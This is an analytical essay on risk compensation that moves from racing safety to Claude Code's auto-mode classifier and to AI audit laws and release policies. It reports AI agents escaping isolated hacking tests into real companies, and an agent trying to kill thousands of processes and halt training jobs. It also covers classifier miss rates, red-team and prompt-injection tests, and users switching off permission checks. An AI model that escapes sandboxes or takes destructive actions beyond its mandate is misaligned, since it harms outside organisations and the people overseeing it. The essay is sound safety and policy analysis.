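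### Racing drivers

Stock-car races hold constant many conditions that vary on ordinary roads, such as weather, traffic and police enforcement. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used records from NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, and found strong support for risk compensation. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they estimated that making cars 10% safer increased reckless driving by about 2%. They also followed five drivers with long careers, who had more accidents as their cars became safer. Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that accidents rose but total injuries fell.

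If "10% safer" means 10% fewer injuries per crash, and 2% more reckless driving means 2% more crashes, injuries fall to 0.9 × 1.02, or 91.8% of their old level. The safeguard prevents 8.2% of injuries instead of 10%, so the extra reckless driving offsets roughly 18% of the gain.

When people respond to a safeguard by taking more risks, the harm may fall on others whom the safeguard doesn't protect. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a rule requiring NASCAR drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. The restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race increased, and so did the danger to spectators and pit crews.

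The offset was larger in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 did not, on average, change the number of driver casualties.

### Why offsets are usually partial, and why they can be slow

People would have to respond very strongly to a safeguard to offset its benefit fully. If it makes each crash 10% less deadly, drivers would have to have 11% more crashes to cancel the gain. Henderson compares this to a price cut, which leads people to buy more of a product but doesn't necessarily raise their total spending on it.

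The earlier models predict large offsets only where safety concerns hold people back and they would gain a lot by taking more risk. This fits racing better than commuting. But even a racing driver with a better restraint still has reasons to be careful, since a crash would wreck the car.

Drivers also cannot compensate for a safeguard they don't notice. Mazzae and colleagues describe a national telephone survey in which many people did not know what anti-lock brakes did or whether their own car had them. Those who knew they had the brakes tended to trust them more than other drivers did. A visible safeguard with a well-known name is therefore more likely to change behaviour than a hidden one.

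People take time to adjust to a change in risk, so a short study can miss an offset that develops slowly. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, which made the roads feel more dangerous. Building Speed reports that car insurance claims fell by 40% but returned to normal after six weeks, and that deaths were back at their old level after two years. People grew less cautious as the roads became familiar again, and drivers may get used to a new safeguard at a similar pace. NHTSA's comparison covered one month with each type of brake, so it would have missed most of a change that took two years.

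Seat-belt laws have been in force long enough for drivers to show a gradual shift toward riskier driving that offsets the benefit, but no such offset has appeared. In one of Anderson and colleagues' estimates, strict laws cut deaths in cars by about 5% in the first year and almost 9% after four years or more, whereas a gradual offset should have made the reduction shrink.

### Claude Code's auto mode

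AI agents allow a more direct test because their makers can record every action they take. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked for approval before each command or change. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They were more selective about plans for whole tasks, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented.

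Auto mode uses a classifier for most approvals. Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. For riskier actions, such as most commands and web requests, a quick filter first checks for danger, and a slower review follows if the filter flags the action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for approval. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

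Anthropic compared auto mode, which uses a classifier to block dangerous commands, with human approval by hiring 1,053 people for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, testers were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would have run if they had. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have caught 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone.

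The testers had less at stake than most users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own code. Someone whose company could lose its database might read more carefully. But boredom affects real users too, and testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how serious any harm in each session was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a working database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

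### How much extra use would cancel the gain

Auto mode was also meant to increase exposure. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, said it would let people run longer tasks with fewer interruptions. The August announcement said auto mode made it more practical to leave models running for hours on large tasks. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps.

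If auto mode led people to run 2.6 times as many sessions (6.3 divided by 2.4) and the rates of harm stayed the same, there would be as many harmful sessions as before. The table starts from 1,000 flagged sessions with manual approval, of which 63 involve serious unrequested harm.

| Sessions in auto mode, compared with before | Harmful sessions | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 24 | 0% |
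| 1.25 times as many | 30 | 15% |
| 2 times as many | 48 | 62% |
| 2.6 times as many | 63 | 100% |
| 4 times as many | 96 | 185% |

The second row matches one of Anthropic's figures. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for others to review). If exposure grew by the same amount, most of the safety gain would remain. But pull requests measure output, and exposure could have grown more, because an agent can run far more commands, with less supervision, for each pull request it completes. The increase may also partly reflect who used auto mode, since keen users may have been more productive and quicker to adopt it.

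The figure of 2.6 assumes, among other things, that the safety systems flag the same share of sessions in both modes. Suppose they flag 1% of manual sessions but 2% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.048% of all auto mode sessions, and exposure would have to grow by a factor of only 1.3 to cancel the gain. If they flag auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, the margin is larger than 2.6.

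Users also chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have had different habits or safer projects. The sessions took place before auto mode became the default, and people who never chose it may use it differently. Random assignment prevented self-selection in Munich, and Anthropic could do the same by giving auto mode to a random half of new users and counting all the harm in both groups.

Exposure also varies from session to session. The 2.4% already reflects the length of those auto mode sessions, but the rate could rise if people start leaving agents to work overnight. Harm could also become more severe. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and to make deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. If auto mode had not caught this, it would have appeared in the table as one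 harmful session, the same as the loss of a few database rows.

The experiment with paid testers gives a much wider margin. Testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so the number of dangerous commands would have to grow nearly eightfold before auto mode let through as many as the testers did. That figure applies only to obviously dangerous commands. The flagged sessions are closer to what happens in practice, so 2.6 is the better guide despite its faults.

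### Careful users and outside tests

How much safety the classifier adds depends on how carefully someone was checking the agent's actions before. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, isn't permission to overwrite its history.

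The classifier missed about nine of the 52 dangerous actions, or 17%, so the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also favours human reviewers, since it includes some cases because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. A reviewer who misses 10% of dangerous actions immediately becomes less safe by switching to a classifier that misses 17%, even with no increase in use. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

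Outside organisations have also tested auto mode, but either with Anthropic or on its behalf. Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

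Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so auto mode could add very little protection in this test.

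### Whether the safeguard increased autonomy

People were already giving agents more freedom without auto mode. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. Almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any command through.

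What auto mode should be compared with depends on how a user worked before. A user who moves from no checks to auto mode gains protection and may not change their exposure at all. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing engineers to bypass checks altogether. Auto mode also suspends the broadest of users' own rules while it is running. For someone who used to approve each command and now leaves the agent alone overnight, both protection and exposure change. How much the change in exposure offsets the added protection overall depends on how many users of each kind there are, but the figures for flagged sessions compare auto mode only with manual approval.

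In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its models through other companies' software. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, the longest stretches of unsupervised work rose sharply, to more than 40 minutes. Experienced users were more likely to let the agent proceed without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often.

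The first half of that finding looks like risk compensation, but the second half makes that reading less certain. A new user who approves every step may be checking nothing, as the paid testers showed, while an experienced user who approves fewer steps but watches the agent and stops it when something looks wrong may be supervising it better. As tasks became more complex, Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. None of this shows that a safeguard caused the longer runs. Users may have learned what the agent did well, or begun to give it larger tasks as the models improved.

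The risks were also mostly small. Only a tiny fraction of actions had irreversible effects, such as sending a message to someone outside. If people extend autonomy mainly to harmless work, the growth in total running time will overstate the growth in exposure.

### Releases and tests at AI companies

AI companies decide which models to release, to whom, and how to test them. These decisions can change exposure to risk far more than any one user's settings. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that by making models more reliable, training on human feedback may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have, but it does not measure this effect.

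In a June 2026 joint safety report on Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A company would release a restricted model alongside a less restricted one if its safeguards determined how widely it could safely release a model. If Anthropic would otherwise have held back a model as capable as Fable, the restrictions increased exposure. If competition would have led it to release Fable anyway, the restrictions only made the release safer. The two releases are consistent with both explanations.

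The accidents of July 2026 are better evidence that companies can trust a safeguard too much. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 agents and that about 700 joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April.

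These reports show that both companies ran dangerous tests behind barriers that did not hold. Trust in the barriers plausibly made the tests riskier, but this is an inference. A company would be unlikely to tell hundreds of agents to practise attacks if it thought they could reach real targets. In that sense, isolation exists to permit more risk, which is justified as long as the isolation works. But if the companies had doubted their barriers, they might have repaired them and then run the same tests.

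The number of agents also matters. In a hypothetical example, a barrier stops 99 of every 100 escape attempts, and each agent makes one attempt. A company that runs 1,200 agents behind this barrier should expect 12 to escape, as many as if it had run 12 agents with no barrier. Real attempts are not independent, so there would usually be no escapes for a long time and then many at once. The long period without escapes could make the barrier look more effective than it was.

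The companies' response is some evidence that their trust in their safeguards had mattered. OpenAI said in August that it had put a two-week pause on training aimed at releasing its latest models. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. They took less risk once they had less confidence in their safeguards, which is risk compensation in reverse and suggests that their earlier confidence had allowed them to take more. But a company might pause after any serious accident, to find the cause or reassure the public, regardless of how much it had trusted its safeguards.

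## Rules proposed for safeguards that can be misused

After the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume. Researchers and legislators have proposed ways to give outsiders more influence over such decisions, and California and Illinois have passed laws on auditing AI companies. A rule that reduces one harmful effect of a safeguard may do nothing about another, or may make it worse. For example, a stricter audit protects customers from false assurance, but it may also lead a company to believe it can safely release a more powerful model.

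| Response | Effect it addresses | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's alignment targets | Repurposing | Helps attackers and competitors | The owner censors openly, or lies |
| Testing for suppressed information | Repurposing | Constant updating | Developers train models to pass |
| Keeping many providers | Repurposing and shared targets | More places to seek dangerous help | One government controls them all |
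| Restricting access to research | Repurposing | Slower, less open science | Leaks |
| Setting standards for auditors | False assurance | Fees and delay | Auditors try to please their clients |
| Limiting exposure | Risk compensation | Lost benefits | The limit rises with every new safeguard |
| Staged release and monitoring | Risk compensation | Later access for most users | Rare harms don't show up in time |

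### Publishing what a model is aligned to

Users can rarely tell whose values a commercial model follows, because companies often don't publish the policies, data and methods they used to align it. Ball and Hackemann want companies to release this information, at least to independent auditors. They suggest extending the existing requirement in the EU's AI Act that providers disclose training methods and data to the authorities.

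Disclosure makes secret repurposing harder but doesn't prevent it. After Grok's South African episode in May 2025, xAI began publishing the chatbot's system prompts. Outsiders could therefore read the July instruction about being "politically incorrect", but only after Grok had begun following it.

Publishing a detailed list of what a filter blocks also shows attackers where to look for gaps. Giving the list only to auditors avoids this, but users then have to trust auditors they didn't choose.

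A government that censors openly has little to fear from disclosure, and the law may not reach a foreign company. For these cases, Ball and Hackemann propose tests that don't need the developer's cooperation. Researchers would ask a model a standard set of questions and record what it withholds or slants. Existing tests are too narrow. Some cover only Chinese censorship or historical figures, and many tests of political bias place models on a left-right scale within a single country. Better tests would cover many countries, also measure authoritarian leanings, and be updated as politics changes.

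A developer who knows the questions in a censorship test can train a model to answer them honestly and leave the rest of its censorship in place. Keeping the questions secret would prevent that, but then the public couldn't check the test. A censor could also use a thorough list of suppressed facts to find out what a model still reveals. Ball and Hackemann add that a certificate of verified alignment could give a company a competitive advantage. If so, it would also attract companies that want trust they haven't earned, as the TRUSTe seal did.

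### A choice of providers

Knowing that a model is slanted helps only people who can switch to another. Ball and Hackemann doubt that any one model can be fully neutral, so they want users to have several to choose from, as newspaper readers do. They ask governments to prevent monopolies and dependence on a single country. Having several models in use would also leave less to gain from misusing any one company's safeguard.

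But the providers have to be independent of one another. China has hundreds of generative AI services, but all of them are under the same rules. A large market's rules can also spread abroad, because a company that must censor its model for one country may find it cheaper to give everyone the censored version.

More providers also mean more places to look for dangerous help. If each provider refuses a request for help with a weapon 99% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one complies is 4.9% with five providers and 18% with 20. Governments could require every provider to refuse a short list of extremely dangerous requests and leave other decisions to the companies, but whoever controls the list could add to it.

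Ball and Hackemann also want to teach users about censorship and manipulation, since even short courses in media literacy have helped people spot misinformation. Noticing that a chatbot has left something out is probably harder than recognising a false headline. Ball and Hackemann also ask researchers to be more candid. Many AI conferences require authors to discuss the possible harms of their work, but a review of such statements from one large conference in 2020 found that most were superficial.

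### Limiting who can obtain research

Some safety research would help attackers as well as defenders. Wittmann and colleagues faced this problem with their 2025 study of the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. They published the paper in *Science* but placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation.

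The material is divided into several tiers by hazard. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement also allows for releasing material that is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

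Reviewing requests takes time and money, and capable researchers without a recognised employer may find it hard to get approval. An approved user could also leak the files, and nobody could then recall the copies.

In AI, tiered access would suit a resource like a collection of successful jailbreaks, which a few specialists need and many attackers want, but not a content filter meant for thousands of small companies. Tiered access also does little to restrain governments and large developers, which can do the research themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who worry most about the people in control of a powerful AI, recommend robustness and AI control but especially emphasize good governance.

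### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills that address false assurance. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Illinois had passed a stricter law, SB 315, that July. The table compares them.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
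|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Auditors that a state agency approves for their expertise | Auditors that register with the same agency | Any competent third party with no financial ties to the developer |
| Who pays | The audited company may pay, at market rates | Auditors pay an annual registration fee | The developer |
| Must developers have an audit? | No | No | Yes, the largest must have one every year |
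| Legal protection for audited companies | No immunity, but the audit is relevant in court | None in the official summary | None |
| Main deadline | Agency criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register by 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes the Government Operations Agency responsible for approving auditors. Applicants must show that they are competent and describe the methods they will use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors, taking into account factors such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

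No company has to hire one of these auditors, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a voluntary framework. Voluntary certification allowed TRUSTe's seal to attract worse websites than average, and it could do the same here if the auditors' tests are weak. Each approved auditor must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report that summarises its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require the report to include how many systems the auditor passed or failed. Without those figures, customers will find it hard to tell a strict auditor from a lenient one.

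The agency must state prominently on its website that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system. Customers may see a company's claim that a "state-approved" organisation audited its product without ever reading that statement.

From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements and sign and date their reports. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer cases to the attorney general.

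SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a company could still sell a general "AI safety" badge without registering.

The rules on conflicts of interest became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version, as summarised, forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but an auditor could apparently discuss a job with a company the week after finishing a favourable report on it.

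Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported the two bills as complementary. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett, the Chamber's witness, called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". A supporter at the same hearing compared AI audits to the financial audits that businesses depend on, but AI auditors have little comparable to the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors apply. SB 813 may help, since the agency must work with experts to identify standards and publish its criteria a year before the register has to open.

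### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit of every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Safe developers that meet these thresholds therefore can't opt out and leave only less safe ones with certificates.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published with redactions. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act also contains the most direct rule against false assurance in any of the three laws, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

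The audit covers compliance with the Act, not the safety of the model. The Act requires each developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so a developer may find it easier to comply if its framework is undemanding. Customers could still read "substantially complied" as "safe".

Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from the report, including from the copies they give the state. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rules cover.

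Auditors may also be hard to find. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that the Act describes a profession that doesn't exist. If only a few firms qualify, each may depend heavily on a few very large clients.

Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result of an audit, and California's agency must consider a similar ban when it approves auditors. But developers choose their auditors and can replace a critical one the following year. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client and hopes to keep it for five more years. If a critical report creates a 40% chance of losing the client, the auditor's expected loss is $4 million, even though no payment depends on the result.

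An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this problem is serious but fixable. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Rechecking a pollution reading is also much easier than rechecking a judgment about an AI company's internal controls.

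Honest audit reports can hurt the company that commissions them. The law firm Cooley warns in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits and that reports may serve as "roadmaps for regulators". It advises developers to consider the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. A developer that takes this advice too far could give its auditor as little information as the law permits.

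### Whether certification should limit liability

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a March 2025 draft of SB 813 that would have given developers immunity from civil claims for harm caused by certified AI systems. Private organisations chosen by the attorney general would have issued the certificates. A later draft proposed a state commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The final law includes neither the immunity nor the commission.

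The case for legal protection is that ordinary lawsuits give developers too little incentive to invest in safety, because many victims never sue and others can't prove what went wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 4% chance each year of causing an accident that costs its victims $500 million. The expected harm is $20 million. Safety work costing $8 million would reduce the chance to 1% and the expected harm to $5 million. If victims recover half their losses, the developer expects to pay $10 million in damages without the work and $2.5 million with it. The $7.5 million saving is less than the work costs, so the developer has no financial reason to do it. If the work also earns full immunity, it saves the developer the whole $10 million, so the developer does it and expected harm falls by $15 million.

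The case against protection is that an immune developer no longer pays for any risk it adds. Suppose a new feature that the certifier didn't examine would earn the developer $3 million and cause $10 million in expected harm. A developer that had to pay for half of that harm would leave the feature out. An immune developer would add it, raising total expected harm from $5 million to $15 million and erasing two-thirds of the safety gain from certification. If the feature caused $20 million in expected harm, the public would be worse off than before certification.

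Partial protection could avoid both problems. Suppose certified developers in the example still have to pay for part of the harm they cause. The safety work is worthwhile for them if their share is below 40%, and adding the dangerous feature is not worthwhile if their share is above 30%. Real legislators can't calculate such a range, and for some products there may be no share that achieves both aims.

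The enacted version of SB 813 gives developers something closer to partial protection than to immunity. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can present the audit as a sign of care, but the court can still find against the developer. The wording does not require a favourable result, so a victim might also use the audit to show that the developer had ignored a warning.

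The Illinois Act offers no such help. It leaves every other legal duty and remedy in place, though it doesn't let private citizens sue over violations of the Act.

### Paying regulators for catching violations

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying auditors for each violation they find can fail to make them diligent. It models a market in which each AI company must use a private regulator. A regulator can pay for good detection methods, or save money and detect nothing. The companies see the regulator's choice before deciding whether to develop AI safely.

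Suppose a regulator spends 1 per company on good methods that catch 60% of unsafe companies, and the government pays it a bounty of 4 for each one caught. If all companies were unsafe whatever the regulator did, it would earn 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 1.4 per company. But companies that know they are likely to be caught will behave safely, so the regulator earns no bounties and loses 1 per company. It does better to stop looking, and the companies can then go back to being unsafe.

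Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With the same payment of 4, a good regulator earns 3 per company because the companies behave safely. A poor regulator's companies are unsafe, and if the government discovers half of these failures, the regulator earns an average of 2 per company. In this example, using good methods earns a regulator more as long as the government discovers more than a quarter of the failures. A government that never checks is in effect paying a flat fee, which gives regulators no reason to do good work.

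Under the Illinois Act, auditors' fees can't depend on what they find, which rules out bounties and leaves something like a flat fee as the alternative. Under SB 813, California can at least punish poor work by withdrawing an auditor's approval, so that the auditor loses future business. But the agency has to discover the poor work first, and the bill doesn't provide for it to repeat any audits.

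Bova and colleagues warn that even where the approach works, generous payments can lead to overregulation, with regulators slowing down companies whose products carry little risk. Their model also assumes that regulators or the government can make an unsafe company slow down, which California's approved auditors have no power to do.

### Putting a weak rule on one company

A rule can also fail because it applies to the wrong company. In the model from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, customers pay more for a safer product, and the AI's creator shares the revenue with the specialist that adapts the AI.

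In the simplest version, if the companies divide the revenue equally, each earns an amount equal to the final product's safety and pays the square of the safety it adds. With no rules, each adds 0.5, because adding more would raise its costs by more than its revenue.

| Rule | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
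| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Creator must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A minimum safety level of 0.9 makes the product less safe, even though the product was already above that level without the rule. The creator knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 even without help, so the creator contributes nothing. The specialist does all the work for a tiny profit because leaving the market would earn it even less.

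Suitable minimums for both companies raise safety and both companies' profits. Each company would be willing to do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rule guarantees that it can.

Illinois's law should not cause this problem, because it regulates large creators. New York City's bias-audit law is more likely to cause it, because it places the duty on employers that use hiring tools. The result depends on customers being willing to pay for safety, which is plausible for a hospital buying a diagnostic tool but less so when strangers bear the risk.

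### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

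The accord could reach companies that are not audited by any state, and it makes directors responsible for safety, which they might otherwise leave to engineers. But a company that breaks its promise risks only embarrassment and political pressure. The public could also mistake a voluntary audit for government supervision and be falsely reassured.

Illinois lets developers follow a federal standard instead of its own Act, but only if the federal standard requires equally strict independent audits. The accord doesn't seem to qualify because it doesn't require anything, though a binding federal version might.

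Embedded evaluators would work inside AI companies instead of visiting once a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting evaluators from outside organisations, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could examine systems that a company uses internally, long before the public sees them. This is important because the July accidents happened during testing, not after release.

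Working closely with a company also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. They may need its permission to publish, and they may make friends among its staff or hope to work there. A company that promised access voluntarily can withdraw it, and may be most likely to do so when evaluators are about to report something embarrassing. Rules on publication and dismissal would therefore matter as much as access, and letting evaluators send findings directly to a regulator would make them much harder to silence.

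### Limits that stay where they are

An audit can show a company how risky its system is, but the company still decides how much risk to take. In the capped model from *Notes on risk compensation*, extra safety adds no exposure once developers have as much exposure as they can use. A regulator could get the same result by setting a limit on exposure.

In the earlier example, safety work doubles from 2 to 4 and k is 1. Before the improvement, the risk is 39% and the developer's expected benefit is 1.21. The results afterwards depend on the limit.

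| Limit on exposure | Risk | Offset | Developer's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the old level) | 22% | 0% | 1.56 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 53% | 1.72 |
| 2 | 39% | 100% | 1.82 |
| None (the developer chooses 3) | 53% | 178% | 1.89 |

Even under the strictest limit, the developer is better off than before because it is more likely to survive and benefit from what it has. Removing the limit increases the developer's expected benefit by about a fifth but more than doubles the risk. A limit of 2 preserves none of the safety gain, even though it is stricter than the developer would choose.

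Exposure is harder to limit in practice because it has several parts. If a regulator restricts the number of users, a company can give each user a more autonomous agent. A limit on the computing power used in training becomes less effective as engineers learn to do more with the same amount, and enforcing it might need the chip-based tools that spies can also use. Any limit also delays benefits, such as the better diagnoses some patients might have had, even if it reduces the offset to zero.

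None of the three state laws limits exposure. The Illinois threshold of 10²⁶ operations determines which developers have extra duties and does not cap the size of their models. The Act also requires developers to explain how they consider the adequacy of their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and so treats better safeguards as a reason to release it.

A limit on an agent's permissions would protect the public best if it didn't rise automatically whenever a safeguard was added. A regulator could, for instance, keep permissions unchanged for six months after a new safeguard is introduced, measure how much harm occurs, and then decide whether to extend them. Companies would press for an early decision, especially if foreign rivals had no such limit. If the regulator always gave in, the extended permissions would still offset the safeguard's benefit, only later.

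### Staged release and monitoring

A company can also release a system to a small group, look for problems and then admit more users. This keeps exposure low while the company knows least about the system, and lets the company check whether a safeguard works as well outside the laboratory as it did inside.

Small trials reveal little about rare harms. If 1,000 people use a system without a serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule, or 3,000 accidents per million users. A trial with 100,000 users and no accidents would lower that upper estimate to 30 per million. The first users may also be unusually careful and are unlikely to include criminals.

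Each stage of a release has to last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and said in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days". A few days might be long enough to reveal an obvious fault, but not a slow change in how much people trust the system.

Monitoring has to continue after the last stage, because users may take more risks as they get used to a safeguard. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

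However, the law defines critical incidents narrowly, covering only deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report a similar event. Regulators who hear only about disasters will learn too late that exposure has been rising. To notice sooner, they would also need reports of near misses and figures on how much people use each system and how much it does unsupervised.

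### Releasing a model once its safeguards are sufficient

Several AI companies have written policies that make a model's release depend on its safeguards. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI may deploy it. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Under certain conditions, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

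Such a policy can amount to deliberate risk compensation. If a company will accept a 1% annual risk of disaster, a safeguard that halves the risk from its current model lets it release one that is twice as dangerous, which cancels the safeguard's benefit. The theory of risk homeostasis described drivers as doing this unintentionally, whereas the company does it under a written rule.

A safeguard that permits a useful product may still be worth having even if accidents don't become rarer, just as society accepts some risk from medicines and aeroplanes because it values what they do. Rejecting release thresholds may also leave companies with no threshold at all. A company with a written rule has at least promised to wait for the safeguard, and outsiders can criticise it if it breaks that promise.

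Three things would make the policy easier to defend. The first is a level of acceptable risk that accounts for people who share the danger but not the profit, which a company has little reason to choose by itself. The second, equally important, is accurate assessment. If a company believes that a filter stops 90% of attacks, it might allow ten times as much use. If the filter stops only 80%, the risk will be twice what the company thinks it is. Third, the policy needs to cover all of a company's models together. Ten releases that each pass the test with an independent 1% risk have a 9.6% chance of causing at least one disaster.

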